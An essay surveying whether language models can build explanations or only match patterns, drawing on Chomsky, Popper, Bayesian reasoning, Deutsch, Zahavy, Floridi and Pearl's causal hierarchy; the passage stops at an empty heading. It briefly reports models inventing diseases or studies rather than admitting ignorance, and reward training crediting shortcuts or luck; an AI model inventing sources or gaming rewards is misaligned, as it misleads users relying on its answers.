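# Are machine learning systems limited to probabilistic pattern-matching, or can they build explanations?

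## The claim and the terms it depends on

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Its designers choose a general structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the program does well on examples. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known machine learning systems, and their examples are enormous amounts of text. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program can build explanations or can only imitate those people have already written.

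*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), a much-discussed case for the second view, argued that chatbots differ from human minds in kind. It appeared in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts are linguists, and Jeffrey Watumull directed artificial intelligence work at a technology company. They named ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Sydney, but most of their conclusions concern machine learning in general.

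### The argument of the 2023 essay

Chomsky and colleagues' central example is a falling apple. If you let go of an apple and say "The apple falls," you are giving a description. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation, as they use the word, includes both and adds a claim about cases nobody has observed (any such object would fall) and a cause (gravity, or the curvature of space-time). It therefore also implies that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They hold that machine learning is limited to description and prediction.

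The difference between matching patterns and having an explanation shows when conditions change. In a kitchen, someone who has dropped ten thousand apples predicts the next fall as well as Newton would. But when an astronaut lets go of an apple in an orbiting station, it hangs beside her. Gravity there is nearly as strong as on the ground, but the apple and the station are falling around the Earth together. This follows from Newton's theory, but someone who had only records of apples dropped on the ground would have no reason to expect it.

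Chomsky and colleagues also value explanations partly because they can be wrong. They describe thinking as conjecture followed by criticism, with error correction gradually narrowing what a person can reasonably consider. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, they prefer an improbable theory that explains something to a probable one that doesn't. They contrast the machine with a child, who builds a grammar from very little speech because, on their account, innate limits restrict which languages the child can learn. They say a program without such limits will learn that the Earth is flat as easily as it will learn that the Earth is round.

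Their argument contains four claims:

1. The systems handle only probabilities.
2. The systems learn the possible and the impossible equally well.
3. The systems posit no causal mechanisms.
4. The systems cannot conjecture explanations and criticise them.

Any of these four claims could be false while the others were true, although Chomsky and colleagues treat them as aspects of one defect. Evidence against one therefore doesn't count against the other three. A program might output only probabilities but compute them from an internal causal model, meaning a description of which variables influence which that is good enough to predict the effect of an intervention. A program might have difficulty learning impossible languages and still never propose a theory. Or it might contain a working model of orbiting bodies, assembled from physics textbooks, but be unable to come up with a new model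 for something the textbooks don't cover.

### How next-token prediction works

The word "probabilities" in the essay refers to something quite specific. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, illustrate this in their chapter *Large Language Models* with the context "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (A real model would spread some of the probability over tens of thousands of other tokens.)

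To write text, a program draws one token according to these numbers, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Suppose it draws "all", and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.9, a number invented for the example. The probability of the two-word continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.40. The same multiplication, carried on token by token, gives the probability of a sentence or a book:

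p(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

In training, the model receives real text and a penalty at each position. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.82 if that token was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". The training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens. On average, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "all" follows this context in 44 of 100 cases, the best probability to give it is 0.44.

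*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the n-gram model, an older technique that estimates the next word by counting what followed the same few preceding words in a collection of texts. Simple counting gives no estimate when those preceding words never occurred together in the collection. A modern language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations governed by the parameters. It computes a distribution for any context, including contexts that nobody has written before, so it has to generalise. The two sides dispute whether its way of generalising ever amounts to more than a very elaborate version of counting, and the training objective alone does not settle the question.

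### What the probabilities are probabilities of

The 0.44 in the example is an estimate of how often one word follows five others in text, not of the chance of any event in the world. Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper from the Hebrew University, to show how much these two probabilities can differ.

Say a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model that completes the sentence "The coin landed on" reproduces how people write about coins, and models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. A model that has to guess the next toss, and is rewarded only for being right, should answer "heads" every time, which means giving that word a probability of 1. The model gives 60 per cent only when someone asks for the odds and it writes them out. All three outputs can be correct, because they are answers to different questions.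 *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes a related distinction between the probability of a token or phrase, calculated from the model's output layer, and a probability that the model writes as text.

Even a model that estimated its text perfectly would reproduce the oddities in what people choose to write. Wagner and Abend cite earlier research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

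Wagner and Abend also discuss belief in a flat Earth, which is directly relevant to the essay. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10 per cent held that the Earth is flat and another 10 per cent were unsure. A model that sampled its replies in those proportions would assert with complete confidence that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten. Wagner and Abend prefer a model that always replies that most people think the Earth is round, that the science supports them, and that a minority disagrees. Both models have learned from sentences claiming the Earth is flat, but only the first uses the number of such sentences as a guide to the Earth's shape.

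The claim that the systems handle only probabilities is true of their output, but it proves less than Chomsky and colleagues take from it. A sentence can be highly probable as text even when the theory it states is daring. For example, "mass bends space-time" is unsurprising in a physics book. This distinction also partly supports the critics, because next-token training rewards a model for matching what people write, and nothing in the objective itself requires the model to keep what people write apart from what is true. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state in words are often poorly calibrated (of the claims given a 70 per cent chance, the share that prove true may be well above or below 70 per cent), though they cite evidence that token probabilities do worse.

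### How training has changed

Chomsky and colleagues described programs that search data for patterns and get better at producing probable outputs. That description fits pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It was already incomplete for ChatGPT, and it fits current systems less well.

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on text that somebody selected for helpfulness rather than on text at large. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole response, a scoring procedure gives the response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the version that OpenAI had used on ChatGPT before the essay appeared, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict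 which responses people prefer.

The larger change came later, when developers began to use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning itself. For example, a model might write eight attempts at an algebra problem with a known answer, each with a page of working, and reach the right result in three. Training then raises the probability of the steps in those three attempts and lowers it for the steps in the other five. Because the reward depends on the result and not on resemblance to existing text, the successful attempts need not resemble anything a person has written. Models that have learned in this way to write out intermediate steps before they answer are called reasoning models. Because each token becomes part of the context for the next, a reasoning model can make a guess, work out a consequence, find a contradiction and start again within one answer. It can therefore at least follow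 the form of conjecture and criticism, though how well it does so has to be tested by experiment.

Wagner and Abend point out that training with rewards changes what a model's probabilities mean. Rewards are given for single responses, not for a distribution, so a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the best response it can find. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. After such training, a probability of 0.44 is closer to a measure of the model's tendency to choose a word, shaped by how well similar choices were rewarded, and no longer estimates how often the word occurs in text.

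A reasoning model still produces a probability for each next token, and critics can say that reinforcement learning only changes those probabilities. A stronger objection is that rewarding correct results treats attempts equally whether they used sound reasoning, a shortcut or luck. Another is that algebra problems come with answers to check against, while most open questions in science do not.

The chatbots of early 2023 are weak evidence of what training can now produce. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on that year's International AI Safety Report, capabilities increasingly improve through refinement after the initial training, but the resulting systems remain uneven and still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

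### Pattern-matching, explanation, conjecture and abduction

Chomsky and colleagues call ChatGPT an engine for pattern matching. In a loose sense all learning finds patterns, including Newton's, so the criticism is meaningful only if pattern-matching means producing an answer by its resemblance to earlier examples, without representing what makes the answer true. Their essay gives the example of a program that might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" by analogy with "John ate".

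An explanation is an account of why something happens and what would have happened under other conditions. This definition follows the apple example, and it lets us test a machine for explanations without first deciding whether it is conscious or "really" understands. A system passes if it gets the changed cases right, such as the apple in orbit, when it cannot have copied the answer. Reciting "because of gravity" is not enough, since the phrase appears throughout the training text.

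Predictive accuracy is not a substitute for explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025) gives the example of Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, a medium that physicists once thought carried light. The two theories make the same predictions, but philosophers of science have argued that relativity explains better, mostly because it does without the ether. If they are right, a system's predictions could match every observation while the system had a worse explanation or no explanation at all.

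A conjecture is a proposed explanation that goes beyond the evidence and can turn out to be wrong. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and observers soon found Neptune. Leverrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists. Einstein eventually explained the discrepancy with general relativity.

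Reasoning from facts to a hypothesis that would explain them is called abduction. The encyclopedia contrasts it with induction, which appeals only to observed frequencies. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then by induction she probably speaks both. Adams and Leverrier had no statistics on how often unseen planets cause irregular orbits. They inferred a planet because it would explain the orbit they were studying. But the distinction between abduction and probabilistic reasoning is less sharp than this suggests. The same entry mentions work by Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger that defines how good an explanation is in purely probabilistic terms, so a system that handles only probabilities could not be ruled out, by definition, from ranking explanations.

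The word "abduction" has two senses, and the difference matters when reading experiments. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term, meant forming explanatory hypotheses. Most philosophers now mean judging them, or inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces his schema, which goes roughly like this. We observe a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this cannot be how anyone gets a new idea, because A already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it before using the schema.

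A test that asks a model to choose the best of four explanations measures its judgement but not its ability to invent explanations. Good judgement does not make up for poor invention, because if the true explanation is not on the list, even a perfect judge will pick what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the best of a bad lot.

### Three readings of "fundamentally limited"

Chomsky and colleagues write that the programs fail "by design" and that their defects are "ineradicable". They also write that machines may one day equal human insight, but that this cannot happen while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. Chomsky was blunter in an interview the following month, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), where he called language models incapable in principle of shedding light on how human beings acquire language. That is a different claim, and it could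 be entirely correct and still leave open whether the models can build explanations. A pocket calculator, for example, can add even though it is a poor theory of how children learn to add.

Read most broadly, "fundamentally limited" means that no system that learns by fitting data can ever reach explanations. People also learn from data, so anyone who holds this view has to explain what else people have. For language, Chomsky's answer is innate structure. That answer narrows the claim to learners that start without the right structure, and it raises the question of whether engineers could build that structure in. One clear case of a learned system producing a new and correct explanation would refute the broad version of the claim.

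A more modest claim is that current language models are limited by their architecture or by the way developers train them. A success by some other kind of program would not be evidence against this claim. A limit that followed from next-token prediction on human text may not apply to a model that has since gone through long reinforcement learning, so anyone making the claim has to specify which training it covers.

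A particular model may also simply be weak at a particular task. A failed test shows only this unless a further argument ties the failure to the model's design, and the next model may pass. The essay has little evidence even of this kind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, complained that Chomsky never checked whether ChatGPT does misread the sentence about stubborn John; the essay presents the misreading only as a mistake that such programs "may well" make. Checking today would settle little, because the sentence and its correct reading have been online since March 2023. Any later model's training data may include them, so a right answer could come from memory.

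## Philosophical arguments that prediction cannot produce explanations

Several philosophers and scientists argue that prediction is the wrong kind of activity to produce an explanation, however well a machine does it. Their arguments concern prediction itself, so they would last longer than a test of one chatbot, which goes out of date when the next chatbot appears.

### Popper's case for improbable theories

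Chomsky and his co-authors took their liking for improbable theories from Karl Popper, whose reasoning is short. Compare these statements:

1. This apple will fall when I let go of it.
2. Every apple released near the ground falls.
3. Every apple, stone or other heavy object released near the ground falls.
4. Every such object released near the surface of the Earth, the Moon or Mars falls.

Each statement implies the ones above it. It cannot be true unless they are, so its probability cannot be higher than theirs. In symbols, if h implies w, then

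p(h) = p(w) × p(h | w)

and the last term is at most 1. Someone who gives the first statement 0.999 might give the others 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. Newton's law of gravitation covers all these cases and also tides and comets, so it could turn out false in many more ways and gets a lower number still. At the other extreme, "the apple will fall or it won't" has a probability of 1 and tells you nothing.

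Popper concluded that high probability cannot be the aim of science, because scientists with that aim would keep weakening their claims. He wanted highly informative theories that survive serious attempts to refute them. Applied to machines, the argument is that machine learning selects for what is probable, so it will select against explanations, which are improbable.

Popper also denied that evidence makes a general theory more probable. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, give the example that, for Popper, seeing one more white swan does not make "all swans are white" more likely. They object that AI raises the probability of whatever agrees with its observations, and therefore rests on a theory of knowledge that Popper rejected. One way to reach Popper's result is to treat each case as independent. If each released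 apple has a 0.99 chance of falling, the chance that a thousand of them all fall is about 0.00004, and for an unlimited number it is zero.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and revise them with Bayes' rule when evidence comes in:

p(h | e) = p(e | h) × p(h) / p(e)

The rule multiplies the prior, the probability of the hypothesis h before seeing the evidence e, by the probability of e if h is true. It then divides by p(e) so that the results for all the rival hypotheses add up to 1.

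The discovery of Neptune shows what this does for a daring theory. Suppose that in 1846 you gave a probability of only 0.01 to the theory that an unseen planet, at the place Leverrier calculated, was disturbing Uranus. The rival theory, that there was no such planet, got 0.99. An astronomer then points a telescope at the spot and finds an object missing from the star charts. If Leverrier was right, that observation had a probability of 0.9. If he was wrong, something would have had to turn up there by chance, with a probability of, say, 0.001. (All these numbers are invented.) Then

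0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.90

One observation has raised the probability of the planet hypothesis from 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, because the theory predicted a particular location. A vaguer theory would have spread its probability over the whole sky, so the same discovery would have supported it much less. Under Bayes' rule, a theory therefore gains more support when it succeeds at the kind of risky prediction Popper admired.

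The calculation needs a prior above zero, because zero multiplied by anything stays zero. Bayesians answer the apple argument by denying that the thousand falls are independent. If gravity made the first 999 apples fall, it will make the last one fall too, and a person can reasonably give gravity itself a probability above zero.

Part of Popper's argument still holds. "There is some planet beyond Uranus" was at least as probable as Leverrier's theory both before and after Neptune was discovered, so anyone who wanted only the highest probability would still choose the weaker statement. A Bayesian has to want informative theories as well as probable ones, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply that preference. This is an objection to the goal of maximizing probability, but it doesn't show that a system that calculates with probabilities must have that goal.

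A language model's word probabilities are not degrees of belief in theories. Adding "or it isn't" to the text "An unseen planet is pulling on Uranus" makes the claim so weak that it must be true, so your degree of belief in it should rise to 1. But the text becomes less probable, because each added token multiplies its probability by a number no greater than 1. Rewording the original as "Uranus feels the pull of a planet nobody has seen" leaves the claim and the belief it deserves unchanged, but a model will almost certainly give the two sentences different probabilities. Selecting for probable text therefore does not inherently favor weak theories. After pretraining, it favors wording that people are likely to use, which is a different fault.

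Velthoven and Marcus's comparison with swans has the same problem. Their example is a program that learns to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Training changes the program's labels, but it doesn't raise the probability of any general statement about cats, because no such statement enters the calculation. A critic could reply that a calculation with no statement about cats may contain no explanation either. And Bayes' rule starts from a list of hypotheses, so Leverrier could have used it to judge how far to trust his hypothesis of a new planet, but not to come up with that hypothesis.

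### Deutsch on guessing and criticism

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, centres his argument on where new hypotheses come from. Like Popper, he holds that people form theories by noticing a problem, guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses, and that nobody extracts theories from data.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter spends part of each year in the underworld. You could replace grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the story would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is the tilt of the Earth's axis, which makes each hemisphere lean away from the Sun for part of the year. Without the tilt, there would be no seasons. Unlike the myth, the tilt also implies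 that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview apparently from 2025, he applied the same account to ordinary learning. He argued that a pupil cannot receive knowledge directly from a teacher and has to conjecture what the teacher means, using the teacher's words and actions as clues. He said this is why everyone ends up with a slightly different version of their native language.

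In the same interview, Deutsch nevertheless argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program capable of every kind of thought people can have, must be possible. A person can imitate any computer by working through its steps with mental arithmetic, so a brain is at least as powerful as a universal computer. No known model of computation is more powerful than that, apart from differences of speed and memory. The difference between a person and a chess program must therefore lie in the program, and someone could in principle write the one that people run. But according to Deutsch, nobody knows what that program does, "even in principle". Velthoven and Marcus report that in 2012 he compared hoping for AGI without that understanding to hoping that skyscrapers will fly if we build them tall enough.

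Language models have not changed Deutsch's mind. He told Sana that they are very useful and that he now writes perhaps twice as fast, but that they lead in almost the opposite direction from AGI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk by Deutsch and Siskin, draws the same contrast. Deutsch considers adding 357 to 753 mindless because the goal is fixed, whereas a gardener keeps revising the idea of what the garden should be while working on it. He is waiting for a book or paper that explains what general intelligence is, and he doesn't expect to see signs of progress in a machine's behaviour.

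Deutsch has allowed at least one exception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The reason for the choice matters to him because he thinks human thought is mostly about choosing one's motives. But choosing the problem seems too strict a requirement for building explanations, since a doctoral student whose supervisor picked the problem can still explain something nobody had explained before.

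An obvious objection to Deutsch is that natural selection produced human creativity without understanding it. On his own account, creativity evolved because it helped early humans learn each other's customs, and they used it for science only much later. So a process with no theory of explanation has already produced beings that explain, as a by-product of selection for something else. Machine learning is closer to that process than to ordinary programming, because engineers choose the objective and the network, and training finds the parameters. Deutsch can answer that one success by evolution gives no reason to expect another from next-token prediction. That is fair, but it changes his argument from one about what is possible in principle to a judgment about whether a particular method is likely to work.

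Deutsch's position is also hard to test. In *David Deutsch*, an older podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a cat that climbs on to a counter and jumps at a door handle, which it has never seen another cat do. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program, perhaps evolved for dealing with undergrowth, that happens to work on door handles. When Patel described a program that makes a fortune from trading, Deutsch credited the person who had the idea for it. He may be right in both cases, but the same answers would fit almost anything a machine could do. That makes them easy to vary, which is Deutsch's own criterion for a bad explanation.

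Deutsch also rejects the Bayesian reply to Popper. Patel suggested that a successful experiment could make the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics more credible even though it was already the best explanation available. Deutsch preferred to say that the experiment would add to the stock of arguments against its rivals, including rivals nobody has thought of yet. This is a reasonable description of how physicists argue, but it gives no reason why a program could not do the same.

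### Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues from a single case, asking whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity. Following Peirce, he distinguishes induction and abduction from deduction, which derives what must follow from accepted premises.

Zahavy then argues by elimination. He says induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory left almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its weight, which is why all bodies fall alike. The one known discrepancy was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to a second planet predicted by Leverrier. Reducing prediction errors would therefore not have led a learning system to rebuild physics. The measurements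 of starlight bending near the Sun that supported Einstein came only after he had published the theory.

Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it would have had to start from the theory's axioms. Zahavy traces those axioms to what Einstein called his happiest thought, that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity. Einstein also imagined a physicist in a closed cabin accelerating through empty space. Objects released together would hit the floor at the same time, as if they were falling, so Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, which means finding a hypothesis by acting something out, in this case in imagination. He thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of it because they have words for falling but no experience of falling.

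Zahavy's concessions narrow this conclusion a good deal. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might also find Einstein's worst mistake. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. The error delayed them by two years. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, choosing among known explanations as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. He expects a machine could learn to jump by running experiments inside a simulated physical world, and mentions Genie, a DeepMind system that learns to generate environments in which a user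 can act. His claim is therefore about language models, and a success by some other learned system would not refute it.

The elimination is doubtful even for language models. Zahavy himself says that Einstein started from a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which worked through fields. He grants that an AI could plausibly detect such a contradiction. A contradiction is a kind of error, and a system can look for one without new measurements. The existing data also contained an unexplained coincidence, the exact match between two apparently unrelated properties of matter, and Einstein said his happiest thought gave it a deep meaning.

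Another problem with the argument about missing prediction error is that language models are a different kind of learner. A program that fitted Newton's equations to planetary positions would indeed have had little error left to correct. But a language model is trained to reduce errors in predicting text, and a reasoning model working on a problem isn't reducing errors about planets.

Zahavy adds that a machine would probably have proposed an extra planet to save Newton's theory. But the best astronomers of the time did the same, and their proposal was an explanation, though a false one. A machine that did this would have fallen short of Einstein, but it would have been doing more than pattern-matching.

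The role he gives to bodily experience is harder to judge. Einstein had never stood in a cabin accelerating through space, and a reader can follow the thought experiment from a paragraph of text. Other great conjectures had less to do with the body. In 1931 Paul Dirac proposed the anti-electron because his equation for the electron had solutions he couldn't otherwise interpret, and physicists detected the particle the following year. One case can't show that every new axiom depends on a physical sensation. Researchers have since begun to test the claim more directly by asking models to rediscover relativity from older physics.

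### The Wright brothers and unlikely beliefs

In their 2024 article *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a related argument about invention. They argue that AI learns from past data and so tends to reproduce what that data supports, whereas people can hold a belief that has little evidence behind it and use it to look for more evidence. They call this mismatch between belief and existing evidence a data–belief asymmetry.

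Their main example is powered flight. In the 1890s, attempts to build heavier-than-air machines had mostly failed, and eminent scientists thought the idea hopeless. Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation except ballooning. A program trained on the expert opinion of the day would presumably have produced the same prediction. Wilbur and Orville Wright asked what would have to be true for a machine to fly. They treated lift, propulsion and steering as separate problems, and when their gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small wings. They flew in December 1903.

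The Wrights' example is convincing evidence that a good theory helps people decide which data to collect, but less convincing evidence against calculating with probabilities. Someone who gives flight a 5 per cent chance of success may still sensibly spend years on it if success would be valuable enough, and may run whichever experiment is likely to be most informative. Bayesians have long used probabilities to make both kinds of choice. Believing more than the evidence supports isn't in itself a sign of insight, since inventors of perpetual-motion machines did the same. The Wrights differed from them by dividing the problem well and using their measurements to correct their mistakes.

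The example supports a more limited worry about language models. A model that predicts what experts will write has learned something different from a model that predicts how much lift a wing produces, and in 1900 only the second would have been much use to an inventor. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model trained on text can also work out how wings behave.

### Abduction or only its appearance

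Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models often produce text that looks like abduction but do not perform abduction. A model learns which tokens tend to follow which. Much of its training text records people's explanations, so its output takes the form of an explanation. But they argue that nothing in this process compares a hypothesis with the world.

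They ask the reader to imagine someone asking a chatbot why a car won't start on a cold morning. The chatbot suggests a weak battery or thickened oil and adds that the battery is more likely, as a mechanic might. On their account, the model mentions the battery because many people have written about batteries when discussing this problem, and it singles out one cause because people usually end such answers that way. They also describe what they call over-abduction, in which a model offers an explanation when the right answer would be "I don't know", sometimes by inventing a disease or a study.

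Floridi and colleagues don't object to doing abduction with numbers. They point out that a program can work out the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms, and that some philosophers regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayes' rule. Igor Douven disagrees with those philosophers and thinks a good explanation deserves more probability than the rule gives it, but a program could add that too. Floridi and colleagues object that a language model's probabilities concern tokens, which is also why Popper's argument doesn't apply directly to such a model.

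In reply to one of five objections, they note that GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, still works by completing tokens, and that its hidden reasoning consists of more tokens that serve as a scratchpad. They say that if developers later added a separate component for abduction, that would confirm that the language model couldn't do it alone.

The difficulty with this argument is that no result seems able to count against it. When a model does well on a test, Floridi and colleagues suggest that its training data probably contained many similar examples. When it fails on altered versions, they take this as evidence that it never understood the problem. Several of the failures they cite also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. And the fact that a model produces its answer one token at a time doesn't show how it arrived at that answer, just as a mechanic's typing a diagnosis one character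 at a time doesn't show how the mechanic reached it.

They also concede more than their conclusion suggests. In a sample exchange they wrote, a chatbot tries to explain why Bob is lying unconscious beside some spilt coffee. They say its answer "clearly shows weak abduction", meaning that it generates hypotheses without committing to one, which is close to what Peirce meant by abduction. They say models lack the later stage of checking hypotheses against reality. But a detective who couldn't leave the office would lack that too. Much of the deficit they describe is a lack of access to evidence, and developers can supply some of that with search and other tools. They reply that needing such help proves their point. They also acknowledge that they had no precise definition of explanation, and that a model's answers may often fit a causal account because language carries causal information.

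Under a definition based on changed conditions, their car example becomes a test. A tester could tell the model that the headlights are bright and the starter turns the engine at its usual speed. A system with a causal model of the car would then stop blaming the battery and thick oil and ask about fuel or the spark, while one that only repeats the usual advice about cold mornings would still recommend a new battery. Both would be completing tokens, so knowing that a system does this doesn't show which kind it is.

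### What a training method can settle

All these arguments except Popper's at some point infer what a system can do from how it came about. Aaronson, who was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, resisted that inference in his reply to the 2023 essay. Chomsky and his co-authors complained that such a program would learn falsehoods if trained on them. Aaronson asked how it could be otherwise, and a child who grows up among people who believe the Earth is flat is likely to believe it too. He answered the complaint that ChatGPT doesn't learn as people do by saying that language models have revealed a lot about the part of human language ability that predicts what comes next. He attributed ChatGPT's refusal to take moral positions to OpenAI's commercial decision to train it to refuse. He didn't address the distinction between predicting that an apple falls and explaining why.

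In the comments under Aaronson's post, one reader objected that Chomsky's criticisms concern what the system is capable of, and that ChatGPT only seems to interpret sentences or learn. Aaronson replied that, in that case, it also only seems to write working code, and may soon only seem to help him with his research. The reader answered that seeming and being differ under some conditions. For example, a cartoon rabbit looks like a rabbit, but you can't cook it. Both had a point. If a difference between real and apparent explanation matters, it has to show up somewhere, and we should look for it under changed conditions, like those of the apple in orbit.

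We can't tell from a training objective what a system will do in such cases. Suppose a physics book contains the words "A stone dropped from 45 metres lands after about", and the next token is "3". A model could memorise that answer, but if its training text includes enough stones falling from different heights, memorising every answer takes more capacity than learning to calculate the time. Next-token prediction therefore somewhat favours models that represent what the text is about. But training may equally produce a collection of shortcuts that work well for the heights people usually write about. The objective rewards either solution if it predicts the text, and which one training finds depends on the data, the network and the amount of training.

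Critics of language models have good reason not to accept fluent performance as a substitute for an argument about training. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) responds to a *Nature* commentary arguing that language models already have general intelligence by the standards we apply to people. He objects that engineers design these systems to produce the outward signs of thought, so using those signs as proof of thought is circular. When a person explains something clearly, we reasonably infer that they understand it, because it is difficult to explain something clearly without understanding it. A model trained on millions of explanations could produce a clear one whether or not it understood. The objection is much weaker when a model correctly answers a question that resembles no familiar example and whose answer was not in the training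 data.

A description of how a system is trained, together with a proof, can establish a limit on what the system can learn in principle. For example, if two different causal structures would produce exactly the same data, no learner can tell them apart from that data alone, regardless of the learner's size or training time. The philosophical arguments are for limits of roughly this kind, but they don't include proofs.

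## What can be learned from prediction: the formal results

Computer scientists have proved one limit of this kind, which concerns knowledge of causes. The proof builds on the work of Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl calls the levels association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association covers what you can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Intervention covers the effects of acting, such as whether taking an aspirin will relieve your headache. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after you took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

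In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argues that you can't answer questions at one level with only information from the level below. A shop can't work out from its sales records alone what will happen if it doubles a price, because customers will react to the change. An experiment can show what a drug does on average, but not how a particular treated patient would have fared without it.

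Chomsky and his co-authors classed "The apple will fall if I open my hand" as a prediction, which they thought machine learning could manage. In Pearl's scheme, that sentence belongs to the level of intervention, above association, because opening the hand is an action. So a system confined to association would lack some of the predictive ability they credited to machine learning.

Pearl's formal tool, the structural causal model, is a list of mechanisms together with probabilities for some unobserved background factors. Each mechanism computes one variable from its direct causes and the background factors that affect it. To represent an intervention, you replace the mechanism for the variable you are controlling with a fixed value and leave the other mechanisms unchanged. Pearl writes P(Y = 1 | X = 1) for the probability that Y is 1 when you see that X is 1, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) for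 the probability when you set X to 1.

### One table, two answers

Suppose you watch two lamps on a control panel. Each is lit half the time, and they match in 80 per cent of cases:

| | Y off | Y lit |
|---|---|---|
| **X off** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **X lit** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X may cause Y, with a random switch turning X on half the time and Y copying X with a probability of 0.8. Or Y may cause X, with the switch controlling Y and X copying Y with the same probability. Both arrangements produce exactly this table, and a pure predictor does equally well under either. If it sees X lit, it should give "Y is lit" a probability of 0.8.

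Now connect lamp X to a battery so that it stays on. If X causes Y, then Y will be lit with a probability of 0.8. If Y causes X, you have only overridden the copying, and Y will be lit with a probability of 0.5, as before. Watching the panel for another year would give you more precise values for the four numbers in the table and would not help you choose. (A hidden timer that drives both lamps could also produce the table, and the answer would then be 0.5.)

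*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a more alarming example with an invented drug. Among patients who take it, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. In this population only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so it mostly goes to people it helps. Someone who had only the survival figures for treated and untreated patients would conclude that everybody should take it.

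### The causal hierarchy theorem

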